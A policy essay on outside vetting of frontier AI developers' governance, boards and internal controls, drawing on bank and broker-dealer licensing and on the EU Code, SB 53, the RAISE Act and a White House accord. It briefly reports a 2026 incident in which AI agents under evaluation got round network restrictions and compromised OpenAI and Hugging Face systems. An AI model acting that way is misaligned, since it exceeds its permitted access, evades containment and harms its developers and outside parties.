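# Vetting the governance, board and internal controls of frontier AI developers before training or deployment

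## Why vet the developer as well as the model

Governance vetting is an outside assessment of how a frontier AI developer runs itself: who directs it, who staffs its safety work, and who checks those staff. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws define them by computing power, revenue or both. The vetting body, which carries out the assessment and makes the decision, could be a government agency or a private organisation under government supervision. Financial regulators have long examined banks and their managers in a similar way before allowing the banks to take deposits. The practice barely exists for AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but have no power to stop the developer.

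Outsiders have mostly scrutinized the models rather than the developers, and a hypothetical case shows what this can miss. Suppose a developer has a rule against releasing any model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Its evaluation team runs the test forty times. The model gets in three times in the first twelve runs. The team decides that the setup was faulty and changes it, and the model never gets in during the remaining twenty-eight runs. The team reports only those twenty-eight. The head of the team answers to the executive in charge of the product, whose bonus depends on a launch before the end of the quarter. The board receives a one-page summary stating that the model passed.

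Everyone involved may have been honest. Test setups do go wrong, and the team may have been right to change this one. An outside tester who borrows the model and repeats the final procedure will probably get the same pass. To learn about the first twelve runs, the tester would have to ask who may discard a run, what the executive's contract rewards, and what went into the board papers. Governance vetting covers these questions. It doesn't replace the test, since how well a company is run doesn't determine whether its model is dangerous. But it gives outsiders a reason to believe or doubt a test result the company reports itself. They have little else to go on for now because, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the labs that build them.

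Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control exists when identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should use that ability. In the invented case, the off switch works, but the board lacks the information to decide to use it, and the evaluators lack the independence to press their concerns.

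How a company handled what its staff saw also played a part in a real incident in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising a brief by a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. Better reporting lines might not have helped them grasp it sooner. Still, testing the model would not show who heard about the May traffic or who had the power to halt the evaluations.

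### The parts of a company that a vetting body examines

A company's board of directors, usually elected by shareholders, hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The board meets only occasionally and knows mostly what managers tell it, which is why the missing runs matter. Boards hand detailed work to committees of a few directors each, such as an audit committee for the accounts or, at a frontier developer, a safety committee that oversees risks from the models. It matters whether those committees include independent directors, who have no tie to the company, its managers or its main investors that could sway their judgment.

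Directors of an ordinary company work largely for the shareholders' financial benefit. A public benefit corporation, a legal form available in Delaware and many other US states, is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must balance shareholder returns against that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The board may give up profit for safety but doesn't have to, and in Delaware only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue over how the board strikes the balance.

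Below the board, many companies divide risk work into three lines. The first is operating staff, here the teams that train and release models, who manage the risks they create. The second is a separate group that oversees risk and compliance, including the compliance staff who check that the company follows the law and its own rules. The third is internal audit, whose employees test the company's controls and report to the board rather than to the managers they test. In the invented case, the evaluators worked for the boss of the product team they were checking, and no internal auditor looked at what they did with the discarded runs.

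An external auditor is an outside firm that examines a company's controls and gives an opinion on them. Internal and external auditors both assess a control's design (whether it would work if people followed it) separately from its operation (whether people did follow it over some period). Financial regulators use the fit and proper test to judge whether a person is competent and honest enough for a senior post, and can block the appointment.

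### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company

Debates over AI law have mostly focused on regulating the model or its use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company. Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

Their first objection to focusing on models concerns the trigger, the fact that brings a developer under a law. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That figure was a rough proxy for being more capable than the best models of the time. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which drew much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from thinking for longer before answering. It also released o1-mini, a far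 smaller model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. It can also be unclear which operations to count, such as those from a training run that crashed and was restarted. A legislature could instead base the trigger on the dangerous ability itself, but then a developer would come under the law only if it tested for that ability and found it.

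They consider rules on use no better. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI that materially affected a consumer's access to jobs or services. It defined a decision so loosely that an employer posting a vacancy on social media might have had to write one. A business that uses a model also has little chance of spotting a tendency to deceive, which, if the model has one, forms in training.

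They list risks that no property of a model would reveal, and these bear most on governance vetting. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign state steals it. It might hire a saboteur because it never vetted its staff, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a weak model that does.

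Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, because the safety of a widely used AI system depends on how well its developer keeps up with new ways of tricking it. American law regulates financial institutions largely as firms, since a lapse in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug law focuses first on the drug, because in most circumstances a pill that has left the factory can't become more dangerous through anything its maker does later. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, purely as an illustration, that regulation could apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. A developer might split itself up to stay under that threshold, but they respond that banking law already has tests for firms under common control.

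They concede that this would miss dangerous models from firms well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to that problem. They conclude only that rules should attach to companies, and they leave open what those rules should require. The options range from disclosure to nuclear-style operating licences, with a chief risk officer who reports to the board somewhere in between, so a reader can accept the whole argument and still reject approval in advance.

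*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, has since added to the technical half of the case. It describes "non-model gains", which are improvements in what an AI system can do that don't come from a better base model. Extra computing at the time of use let Qwen3-4B, a small open model, perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model. Surrounding software can also produce gains. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and the combination found a previously unknown security flaw. Restricted assets such as classified data can improve a system too, though outsiders can hardly estimate by how much. A test before release measures the model only with the tools and budget the testers thought of, and someone may find better ones a month later.

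A developer can keep monitoring its models after testing ends. Goemans and colleagues suggest an internal policy that requires a fresh review whenever the developer deploys a model with extended reasoning. They caution that this does little about outsiders who download an open model and build the surrounding software themselves. They also accept that the base model still limits what any add-on can achieve, so testing models remains necessary. Ball, who took a job at OpenAI shortly afterwards, returns to the subject in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional. It suggests that models may come to change hourly and differ from one user to the next, so that the model that passed the test would no longer exist.

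### Why drug licensing is a poor pattern

People who want AI checked before release often compare it to medicines, as Hatheway does. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined what that comparison assumes. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. These two powers reinforce each other, because a firm that needs approval runs more tests and follows the regulator's wishes more closely in running them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate this way because drugs meet certain conditions, few of which frontier AI meets.

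Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model keeps changing as developers and their customers train it further or add software around it. It is therefore hard to say when a model has become a new product, or whether an accident with one version is evidence about another. A model can also leak even if it never goes on sale, whereas a failed drug left on the shelf harms nobody. The danger from a model therefore starts before the point at which a drug regulator would decide whether to approve it.

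Catastrophic harm from AI is also harder to measure than harm from a drug. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, and drug trials can include enough patients to estimate its probability. For catastrophic harm from AI, there is no agreed warning sign and no large sample from which to make such an estimate. Testers look for the harms they can imagine and may miss others. Carpenter and Ezell note that the financial stress tests before 2008 did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

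Oversight of AI developers is also thin. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Even the FDA's oversight has gaps. Firms owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. A developer can also move its work to a country with weaker requirements.

Carpenter and Ezell say that this does not prove impossibility. The federal drug law of 1906 let officials inspect products and remove them from the market, but the government could not review drugs before sale until the 1930s, and manufacturers did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962.

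Governance vetting avoids part of the difficulty because a company is easier to identify than a model. Carpenter and Ezell also note that regulation often creates the compliance departments through which an agency observes a firm, so vetting companies might provide some of the visibility that a later approval regime would need. The measurement problem remains, because nobody has a large enough sample of AI developers with and without safety committees to estimate how much a committee lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

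### Paperwork and incumbents

One objection is that vetting turns into form-filling. Goemans and colleagues grant the risk but reply that it is prudent to prepare such mechanisms before model testing visibly fails. That is a reason to start vetting, but it doesn't explain how to keep it from becoming form-filling. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more practical, and would accept a company's account of who can stop a model only if it contains a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. They most value the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. In the invented case, this means asking the developer for the last launch that an evaluator's objection changed.

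This would be harder to fake than a policy document, but a company that knows the assessor counts changed decisions can still stage a few. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that staff may log dissent only after the decision. They base their case on fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord with which any worker can stop a Toyota production line, and not on trials at AI companies.

A company can also write itself easy rules and follow them fully. Ball admits in Hyperdimensional that the auditors he wants would at first only check labs against the labs' own safety frameworks. He argues that nobody else can yet write better ones, and that auditors working inside several labs would learn what good practice looks like. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, and Ball was about to join one of the labs when he made it.

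The other objection is that vetting protects the leading companies, which can afford the lawyers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as recounted in Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond that vetting would apply only above a high spending threshold, which a start-up never reaches. The threshold protects small firms well, but it does less for a challenger that has just crossed it and must build in a year the compliance staff that its rivals assembled over several. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes duties that rise in tiers, and waiting periods for people who move between regulator and industry, but it offers no evidence from AI that either works.

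Reviewing models instead of companies can also favour incumbents. Under an executive order of June 2026, a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a scheme in which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The White House finalised the scheme in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Only the big companies had read it, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has for decades published thresholds such as encryption key lengths while keeping its assessment methods secret. A vetting body could likewise publish its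 criteria for boards and auditors, so that newcomers would at least know what requirements they had to meet.

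## How financial regulators license a new firm

Bank and securities regulators publish their entry requirements and check them in a set order. A new US bank must satisfy two agencies before it opens, and a new US stockbroking firm must satisfy an industry body. A new British bank can open early under tight limits while it finishes building its controls. Both bank procedures fit the Basel Core Principles, which are standards agreed by bank supervisors from many countries. Under the principle on licensing, a supervisor should examine a proposed bank's owners, board, senior managers, business plan, internal controls and expected finances, and should have the power to reject the application.

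### A US bank with insured deposits

To open a national bank that takes deposits from the public, founders need a charter, or licence to operate as a bank, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury. They also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays customers, up to a limit, when a bank fails.

The founders of a new bank meet the regulators before they file anything. Under the OCC's *Comptroller’s Licensing Manual* (2021), this meeting is normally compulsory and every founder should attend. Beforehand, the founders send a description of the planned business, their biographies, the name of the chief executive, the amount of capital they propose to raise, and a summary of any deals between the bank and its insiders. The FDIC will also read a draft application and expects to give overall feedback within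 60 days, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

The formal application centres on a business plan. The FDIC wants the plan to include financial projections for the first three years (Chorazak, Freas and colleagues, *Bank Charter Update*, 2026). Each founder, director, executive officer and principal shareholder normally submits fingerprints and a biographical and financial report, and consents to a background check. The founders certify that the application contains no material misrepresentation or omission.

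The OCC then considers whether the founders know banking law, whether the managers and directors have experience relevant to the bank's products, and whether the bank has enough capital for its business plan. It also considers whether the bank can expect to make a profit, whether it will operate safely, and whether it poses an acceptable risk to the insurance fund. A bank that will lend must explain how it will serve borrowers throughout its community, including poorer neighbourhoods. Most of these are matters of judgment. Capital is the easiest to quantify, but the right amount still depends on the bank's plans.

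Two refusals in the summer of 2026 show that the OCC judges whether a bank's proposed leaders are competent to run its particular business. In July, in OCC's *Corporate Decision #1381* (2026), it rejected a proposal by the money-transfer company Wise for a trust bank, which would look after assets for clients. Wise's existing US business had long-standing failings in its controls against money laundering. The OCC added, as quoted by Payments Dive, that the organisers had "failed to select appropriate directors and management officials with sufficient experience" of those controls or of trust work. Two weeks later, in OCC's *Corporate Decision #1384* (2026), it refused a full-service charter to bunq, a Dutch online bank. The company planned to make credit cards one of its main US products, but its proposed directors had not shown that they understood how credit risk differs between America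 and Europe, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Says No to Bunq US Banking License Bid*.

If an application passes, the OCC grants preliminary approval, which lets the founders proceed but not open for business. The OCC splits the decision so that founders get an answer before they spend more on raising capital and hiring staff. They then recruit, write policies and prepare premises. The preliminary approval expires if they haven't raised the capital within 12 months or opened within 18, unless the OCC grants an extension.

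The FDIC's *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026) introduced a similar split for insurance. Davis Polk gives this timetable for applications received after 15 August 2026:

| Deadline | What the FDIC does |
|---|---|
| 3 business days after filing | Acknowledges the application |
| 30 days after filing | Reviews the plan, ownership and management team, requests missing information, and starts background checks on directors and senior executives |
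| 90 days after filing | Interviews the founders |
| 120 days after filing | Issues a contingent authorisation, if warranted, with a list of conditions to meet before opening |
| 12 months after contingent authorisation | Completes its review of contracts, compliance policies and internal controls, and gives its final decision |
| 18 months after contingent authorisation | Has examined the bank, 30 days before the planned opening, and issued the insurance certificate |

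The examination before opening matters because the early review mostly covers plans. At the examination, regulators can meet the compliance staff that the founders had only described on paper. They still can't see how controls perform over time, since the bank has no customers yet, so some conditions continue after it opens. A 2004 OCC form required new banks to get the agency's agreement before appointing any director or executive officer during their first two years. Without such a condition, founders could win approval with an experienced team and replace it soon afterward.

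In the year to 30 April 2026, the FDIC approved 14 applications for deposit insurance and denied none, and applicants withdrew two, according to the FDIC's *Transparency & Accountability* page. The agency met its goal of approval within 120 days of a substantially complete application in ten of the 14 cases. The OCC received 40 applications for new charters in the 18 months to August 2026, compared with an average of fewer than four a year from 2011 to 2014 (OCC, 2026).

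### A broker-dealer joining FINRA

A broker-dealer buys and sells securities for customers or for itself. Most US broker-dealers that deal with the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that enforces rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under FINRA's Rule 1013, an applicant submits a detailed business plan, written procedures for supervising its staff, and other documents. Its representatives then attend a membership interview.

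FINRA decides whether to admit a firm by the standards in its rule *1014. Department Decision*. The first three are that the application and its supporting documents are complete and accurate, that the firm and its people hold every licence and registration they need, and that they are capable of complying with securities law. The consultancy InnReg counts 14 standards in all in its *FINRA Rule 1014 Explained*.

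FINRA has to reach a finding on each standard. The OCC lists factors that it "considers", which leaves it freer to weigh a strong board against an untested product. Separate findings make a refusal easier to explain and to appeal. They also make it harder for an assessor to act on a general unease that no standard covers, although a standard as broad as "capable of complying" leaves some room to do so.

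FINRA has also used a presumption to put the burden of proof on applicants. In 2019 it proposed to presume that an application should be denied if the firm or its people faced pending arbitration claims, according to an SEC notice. The applicant could still be approved if it overcame the presumption.

FINRA has 180 days to process a substantially complete application, and the applicant has 60 days to answer the first request for more information. These limits come from FINRA's *How to Become a Member*, an older guide that still cites the rule numbers of FINRA's predecessor. FINRA can also admit a firm with restrictions on its business, and the firm must apply to have a restriction lifted. According to FINRA's *Membership Decision* guide, the staff then consider why they imposed the restriction, how the firm has operated since, whether its owners or supervisors have changed, and any new evidence.

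### A British bank in mobilisation

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, authorises new banks. The Financial Conduct Authority, which polices how firms treat customers, must consent. The two run a joint unit that helps founders prepare, described in the Bank of England's *New Bank Start-up Unit*. Firms typically spend 12 to 24 months preparing before they formally apply, according to slides from the New Bank Start-up Unit (2019). The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as originally passed, gave the regulator six months to decide on a complete application and twelve on an incomplete one. The government announced in 2025 that it would shorten both periods.

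The regulators look for a board on which no individual has undue influence and independent directors can challenge the executives. A start-up may not be able to afford all this at once. Investors may hesitate to pay for a bank's computer systems when it might never get a licence, but a regulator can't responsibly license an ordinary bank without them.

In Britain, a new bank can open in stages through a process called mobilisation. The Prudential Regulation Authority authorises the bank with restrictions, and the bank then has up to 12 months to finish its systems, hire staff and sign up suppliers. The Bank of England says it needs at least a chief executive and one other executive at the start. During mobilisation it may hold no more than £50,000 in total deposits, according to *UK Banking Licence in 2026*, a guide from Crassula, a company that sells banking software. Depositors would therefore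 lose very little if the bank failed at this stage. The Bank of England expects firms to use the time only for the last stages of development, and a company that already has the money and infrastructure can skip mobilisation. Up to 2019, firms that used it took eight months on average.

An enforcement notice from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describes a bank that left mobilisation without the capital it needed. The bank didn't tell the PRA about the shortfall, and the bank and its parent company repeatedly misled the PRA about how much capital they had. Capital is one of the easier things for a regulator to measure, so a vetting body that lifted an AI developer's restrictions based on the developer's own account of its controls would be in a worse position.

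The Bank of England lists 69 banks authorised since 2013. Of these, 40 were new UK banks, or roughly three a year.

### Why refusals are rare

The FDIC decided or closed 627 applications in the year to April 2026 and denied none. That total covers the five kinds of application that it reports, including mergers and new branches. A regulator can stop a weak applicant at many points before a refusal, and most of these are not counted as refusals, so the lack of denials does not necessarily mean that the FDIC approves applications without scrutiny.

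Some founders give up after the first meeting or after comments on a draft. Others file and have their application returned. Under the OCC's *Filing Decision Process* (2026), the agency returns a filing that lacks essential information before doing any meaningful work on it. It can also return one later if the founders' answers are inadequate, for example if they have not fully defined how they will manage risk. A return is not a denial, even when the missing information is the governance plan.

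Other applicants withdraw, and the SEC considered one such case in an opinion quoted in BrokeAndBroker's *SEC Rejects Appeal By Failed Buyer of FINRA Broker Dealer*. The case concerned a change of ownership, not a new member, but the reasoning is relevant to both. The SEC held that even if a FINRA employee had asked the firm to withdraw, an informal request was not a FINRA decision, and the firm could have declined and continued with its application. An informal request from a regulator can therefore end an application without a decision that could be counted or appealed.

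Whether a failed application is recorded as a withdrawal or a denial can depend on timing, as bunq's history shows. It first applied for a US bank charter under President Biden and withdrew at the beginning of 2024, when the OCC was approving few such requests. It got a US broker-dealer licence in October 2025, applied for a charter again in January 2026, and was refused in August. An annual table would list the first application as a withdrawal and the second as a denial, although bunq was seeking a charter both times.

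Firms also have good reason to withdraw applications they expect to be denied. The OCC now plans to publish every denial, and Wise's shares fell by about 9 percent on the day the refusal of its application became public, according to the law firm Katten. Later applicants can learn from published denials what the agency expects. Publication may also lead more of them to withdraw before a decision, which would make the agency look more lenient.

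Screening can improve an application as well as lead to its rejection. Deposit insurance applications took an average of 309 days from first filing, but 136 days from when they were substantially complete, so more than half of the average wait was spent completing the application. Some of that time may have gone to pointless paperwork, and some to founders hiring a better finance chief because the FDIC objected to the first.

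None of this proves that the screening is good. The Start-up Unit's slides list difficulty raising capital as one reason fewer firms reach each later stage, and a firm that runs out of money hasn't necessarily failed a governance test. A body vetting AI developers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing how many developers reached each stage, how many left at that stage and why, and what each successful applicant had to change.

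### The fall in new US banks after 2010

Strict licensing may have its largest effect on people who never apply. American founders opened more than 130 new banks a year on average from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, blames regulators, who he says signalled for over a decade that applicants "need not apply". If he is right, a licensing regime for AI could keep out new developers even if it rejected no applications.

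In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014), both then at the Federal Reserve, tested the broader claim that regulation caused the fall. Using nearly 118,000 observations, covering almost every US county in every year from 1976 to 2013, they estimated how the chance of a new bank opening in a county depended on interest rates, population, income and the regulatory regime. A second version started in 1999 and added unemployment and borrowers' credit records. Low interest rates matter because a new bank has no older loans still earning higher rates, so its profit margin follows current rates more closely than an established bank's does.

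They represented regulation with a variable that switches on in 2010, the year of the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial rules after the crisis. They then turned the variable off to estimate how many banks would have opened under the economic conditions of 2013. The version of their model starting in 1999 predicted 136 new banks for 2006, the last year before the crisis affected banking, and 34 for 2013 without any new regulation. So about 75 percent of the fall in new banks would have happened anyway.

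Adams and Gramlich then ran the calculation the other way, with the healthy economy of 2006 and the switch turned on. The prediction fell to about nine banks, a drop of 94 percent. The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause alone could have put off the same founder. The second figure also includes effects other than regulation, because interest rates near zero and a new fear of risk arrived at about the same time and the switch picks those up too. They conclude that regulation alone could account for anything from 0 to 93 percent of the fall.

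They found that existing banks also largely stopped opening branches in new markets, which is evidence against blaming licensing in particular for the lack of new banks. Some in the industry blamed the FDIC's 2009 decision to make new banks stick to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. That rule didn't apply to existing banks, so something else must have discouraged them from expanding, possibly other regulation.

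New banks remained rare after conditions improved, which suggests that low rates and a weak economy were not the main cause. Founders opened nine banks in 2023, even though the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate above 5 percent by July of that year. Using national figures for 1960 to 2023, Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) find in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* that technology had the largest effect. Online banking lets a large bank serve a distant town without a branch, which leaves less room for a new local bank.

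The study's evidence also has problems. It has 64 annual observations, and its main measure, investment in information technology, rose for most of that time along with much else in the economy. The effect of this investment loses statistical significance when the analysis includes a measure of how many people use digital banking. One of the study's measures of regulation is the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes rules for the whole economy.

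Jones and colleagues' closest measure of licensing is the capital new banks open with, since regulators can require more before they approve a plan. In 2023 conditions, cutting opening capital by one standard deviation would have added seven banks a year. As they stress, this wouldn't restore the old numbers, but it would nearly double the nine that opened. They are inconsistent about the effect of also cutting the page count, giving 13 extra banks in one place and five or six in another.

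The recent surge in OCC applications gives some support to Gould, because filings rose after the agency started encouraging them. But many came from trust banks and digital asset firms, so they are weak evidence about ordinary local banks. Only four new banks opened nationwide in 2025, according to American Banker's *Will the slow pace of new bank formation pick up in 2026?*. Neither study separates licensing from the rest of bank regulation, so the fall doesn't establish that strict licensing kills competition. The near-absence of refusals doesn't show that strict licensing is harmless either.

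### What carries over to AI developers

The two-step approval would suit AI well. Before paying for the computing power to train a new model, a developer could seek preliminary approval of its plans for a safety committee, a compliance function and an external auditor. The regulator would grant final permission only after inspectors had met the people and seen the reporting lines in use. An expiry date would also help, since a committee approved 18 months ago may have lost half its members.

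Besides reading documents, inspectors could run a drill. In the invented case of the discarded test runs, they could ask the evaluation team to report a mock bad result, then see whether it reached the board and how long it took. The drill would not fully reproduce real conditions, because the team would know that someone was watching and no executive's bonus would depend on the outcome.

A body that vets AI developers can also attach conditions to its approval and, in particular, follow FINRA's practice of telling a firm what evidence will count when it asks for a restriction to end. The body could also adopt a presumption against approving a developer with an unresolved security incident. The developer would then have to show that it had fixed the cause, rather than the body having to prove that the developer was still unsafe.

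Restrictions like those used in mobilisation need more redesign. The £50,000 limit protects customers by capping the amount they can lose. A limit on an AI developer's customers wouldn't cap the harm in the same way, because a model can do damage before release, as in the Hugging Face incident. The restrictions would have to cover what happens inside the company, such as which networks a model can reach and how much computing power the developer may use. Most frontier developers also already have powerful models in use, so a vetting body couldn't hold the inspection before they open and would have to tie it to some other event.

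Capital ratios have no counterpart in AI. A bank's capital absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to pay, gives the owners a reason to be careful because the money is theirs, and lets supervisors compare banks. No ratio of safety staff to computing power does any of these things. A cash reserve could compensate some victims but couldn't reverse a catastrophe.

Bank supervisors can also learn by comparing banks that failed with banks that survived, and more than 9,000 have opened in the US since 1960. There is no comparable record of AI developers, so a vetting body that required three independent directors on a safety committee couldn't check whether two would have been enough.

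## What governance duties frontier developers already have

Frontier developers already have some duties over how they organise themselves, although nobody in Europe or the United States licenses them the way regulators license banks. A vetting body could start from the documents those duties produce. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 is a California law, and the RAISE Act is a New York law. The White House Accord is a one-page promise that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. China requires a security assessment before some AI services open to the public.

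| Regime | Governance duty | When | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assign, fund and describe responsibility for the gravest risks | Signatories since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal governance; run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | Since 1 January 2026; yearly review of the framework | State Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation of the framework and reporting duties |
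| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework; file ownership and contact details | From 1 January 2027; new filing at least every two years | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Up to $1,000 a day for a missing filing; larger penalties for other duties |
| White House Accord | Set up controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Target dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | The company's own auditor and directors | No penalty in the Accord |
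| China, security assessment | Report on safety managers and safety organisation | Before public launch | Cyberspace authorities and police | Orders to correct; suspension of the service in serious cases |

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. A model is presumed to fall under this duty if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The act gives little detail on how a company should divide the work internally. The Code, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers this in the eighth of the ten commitments in its safety and security chapter.

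A developer that signs the chapter agrees to assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that management, and assuring the board that all of it is adequate. The Code describes an arrangement that counts as compliance. A board committee oversees how the company handles risk, and the executives who run research and products manage the risks their work creates. At least one other executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them. A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar post, assures the board that the system is adequate. This arrangement resembles the three lines model, with a board committee above the lines.

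In the invented case of the discarded test runs, the Code's suggested arrangement would still have let the product executive manage the risk, but a second executive from outside the product business would also have monitored it. However, a signatory may choose a different arrangement that suits its structure, and the general rule includes internal audit only "if available", so a company with no internal auditors could still claim to comply.

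The board must also check whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as pay that does not encourage excessive risk-taking, staff who use the internal reporting channels, and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns. An assessor could ask for the survey results, but the Code sets no minimum score.

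Signatories describe in a safety framework how they have allocated responsibility. They must finish the first framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finishing it, so the Office should have it before release. The framework doesn't need the Office's approval, but the Office can demand more documents and evaluate the model, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Neither can reject a chief risk officer as unfit, as a bank supervisor can.

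Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means. The Commission can impose fines for breaches of the act, so to fine a company over an unclear division of responsibility, it would probably have to show that this had led the company to neglect its duty to assess or reduce a risk.

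### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of it. The law doesn't specify these practices, so it doesn't require a safety committee or internal auditors.

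A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. The Attorney General can enforce this duty, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is much easier to prove that a company missed a promised quarterly review by three independent directors than that it failed to provide "appropriate senior oversight". Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. An assessor could compare successive versions to see whether a company had removed a promise shortly before it would have had to keep it.

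SB 53 is more specific about staff who raise concerns. A large developer must give employees who work on the gravest safety risks an anonymous channel to report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Each month, it must update the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, though it doesn't have to share a report with a director accused in it. In the invented case, an evaluator could have used the channel to tell the board about the first twelve runs if she believed that leaving them out broke the law. But the launch was due before the end of the quarter, so the directors might have heard about the runs too late.

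The framework requirements in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follow California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) can make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The text published by the New York State Senate has no section devoted to whistleblowers.

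New York goes further than California on registration. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. The statement gives the company's ownership structure, business addresses and points of contact. The developer must update it at least every two years, and also when ownership or anything else material changes. Large developers share the cost of the programme through fees.

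The DFS also regulates New York's banks, so it already knows how to vet owners and managers. The RAISE Act requires AI developers to disclose their owners, but it doesn't require the DFS to vet those owners or the developers' managers, whereas a new bank's principal shareholders undergo background checks. The filing would still give a vetting body a reliable starting point for working out who controls a developer. The DFS can also consider further reporting requirements that advance the act's aims, which might let it ask about boards and safety staff later without a new law.

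The penalties for not filing are small. A developer that never filed would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the heavier duties begin. For the act's other duties, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while other summaries give $3 million for repeat violations. The controlling figure is in section 1427 of the amended act. According to Davis Polk, the DFS office enforces some provisions and the Attorney General enforces others.

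### The White House Accord

The Accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", carries the signatures of President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

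1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the teams running the controls, receive their reports and those of the auditors, and ensure that problems are fixed.

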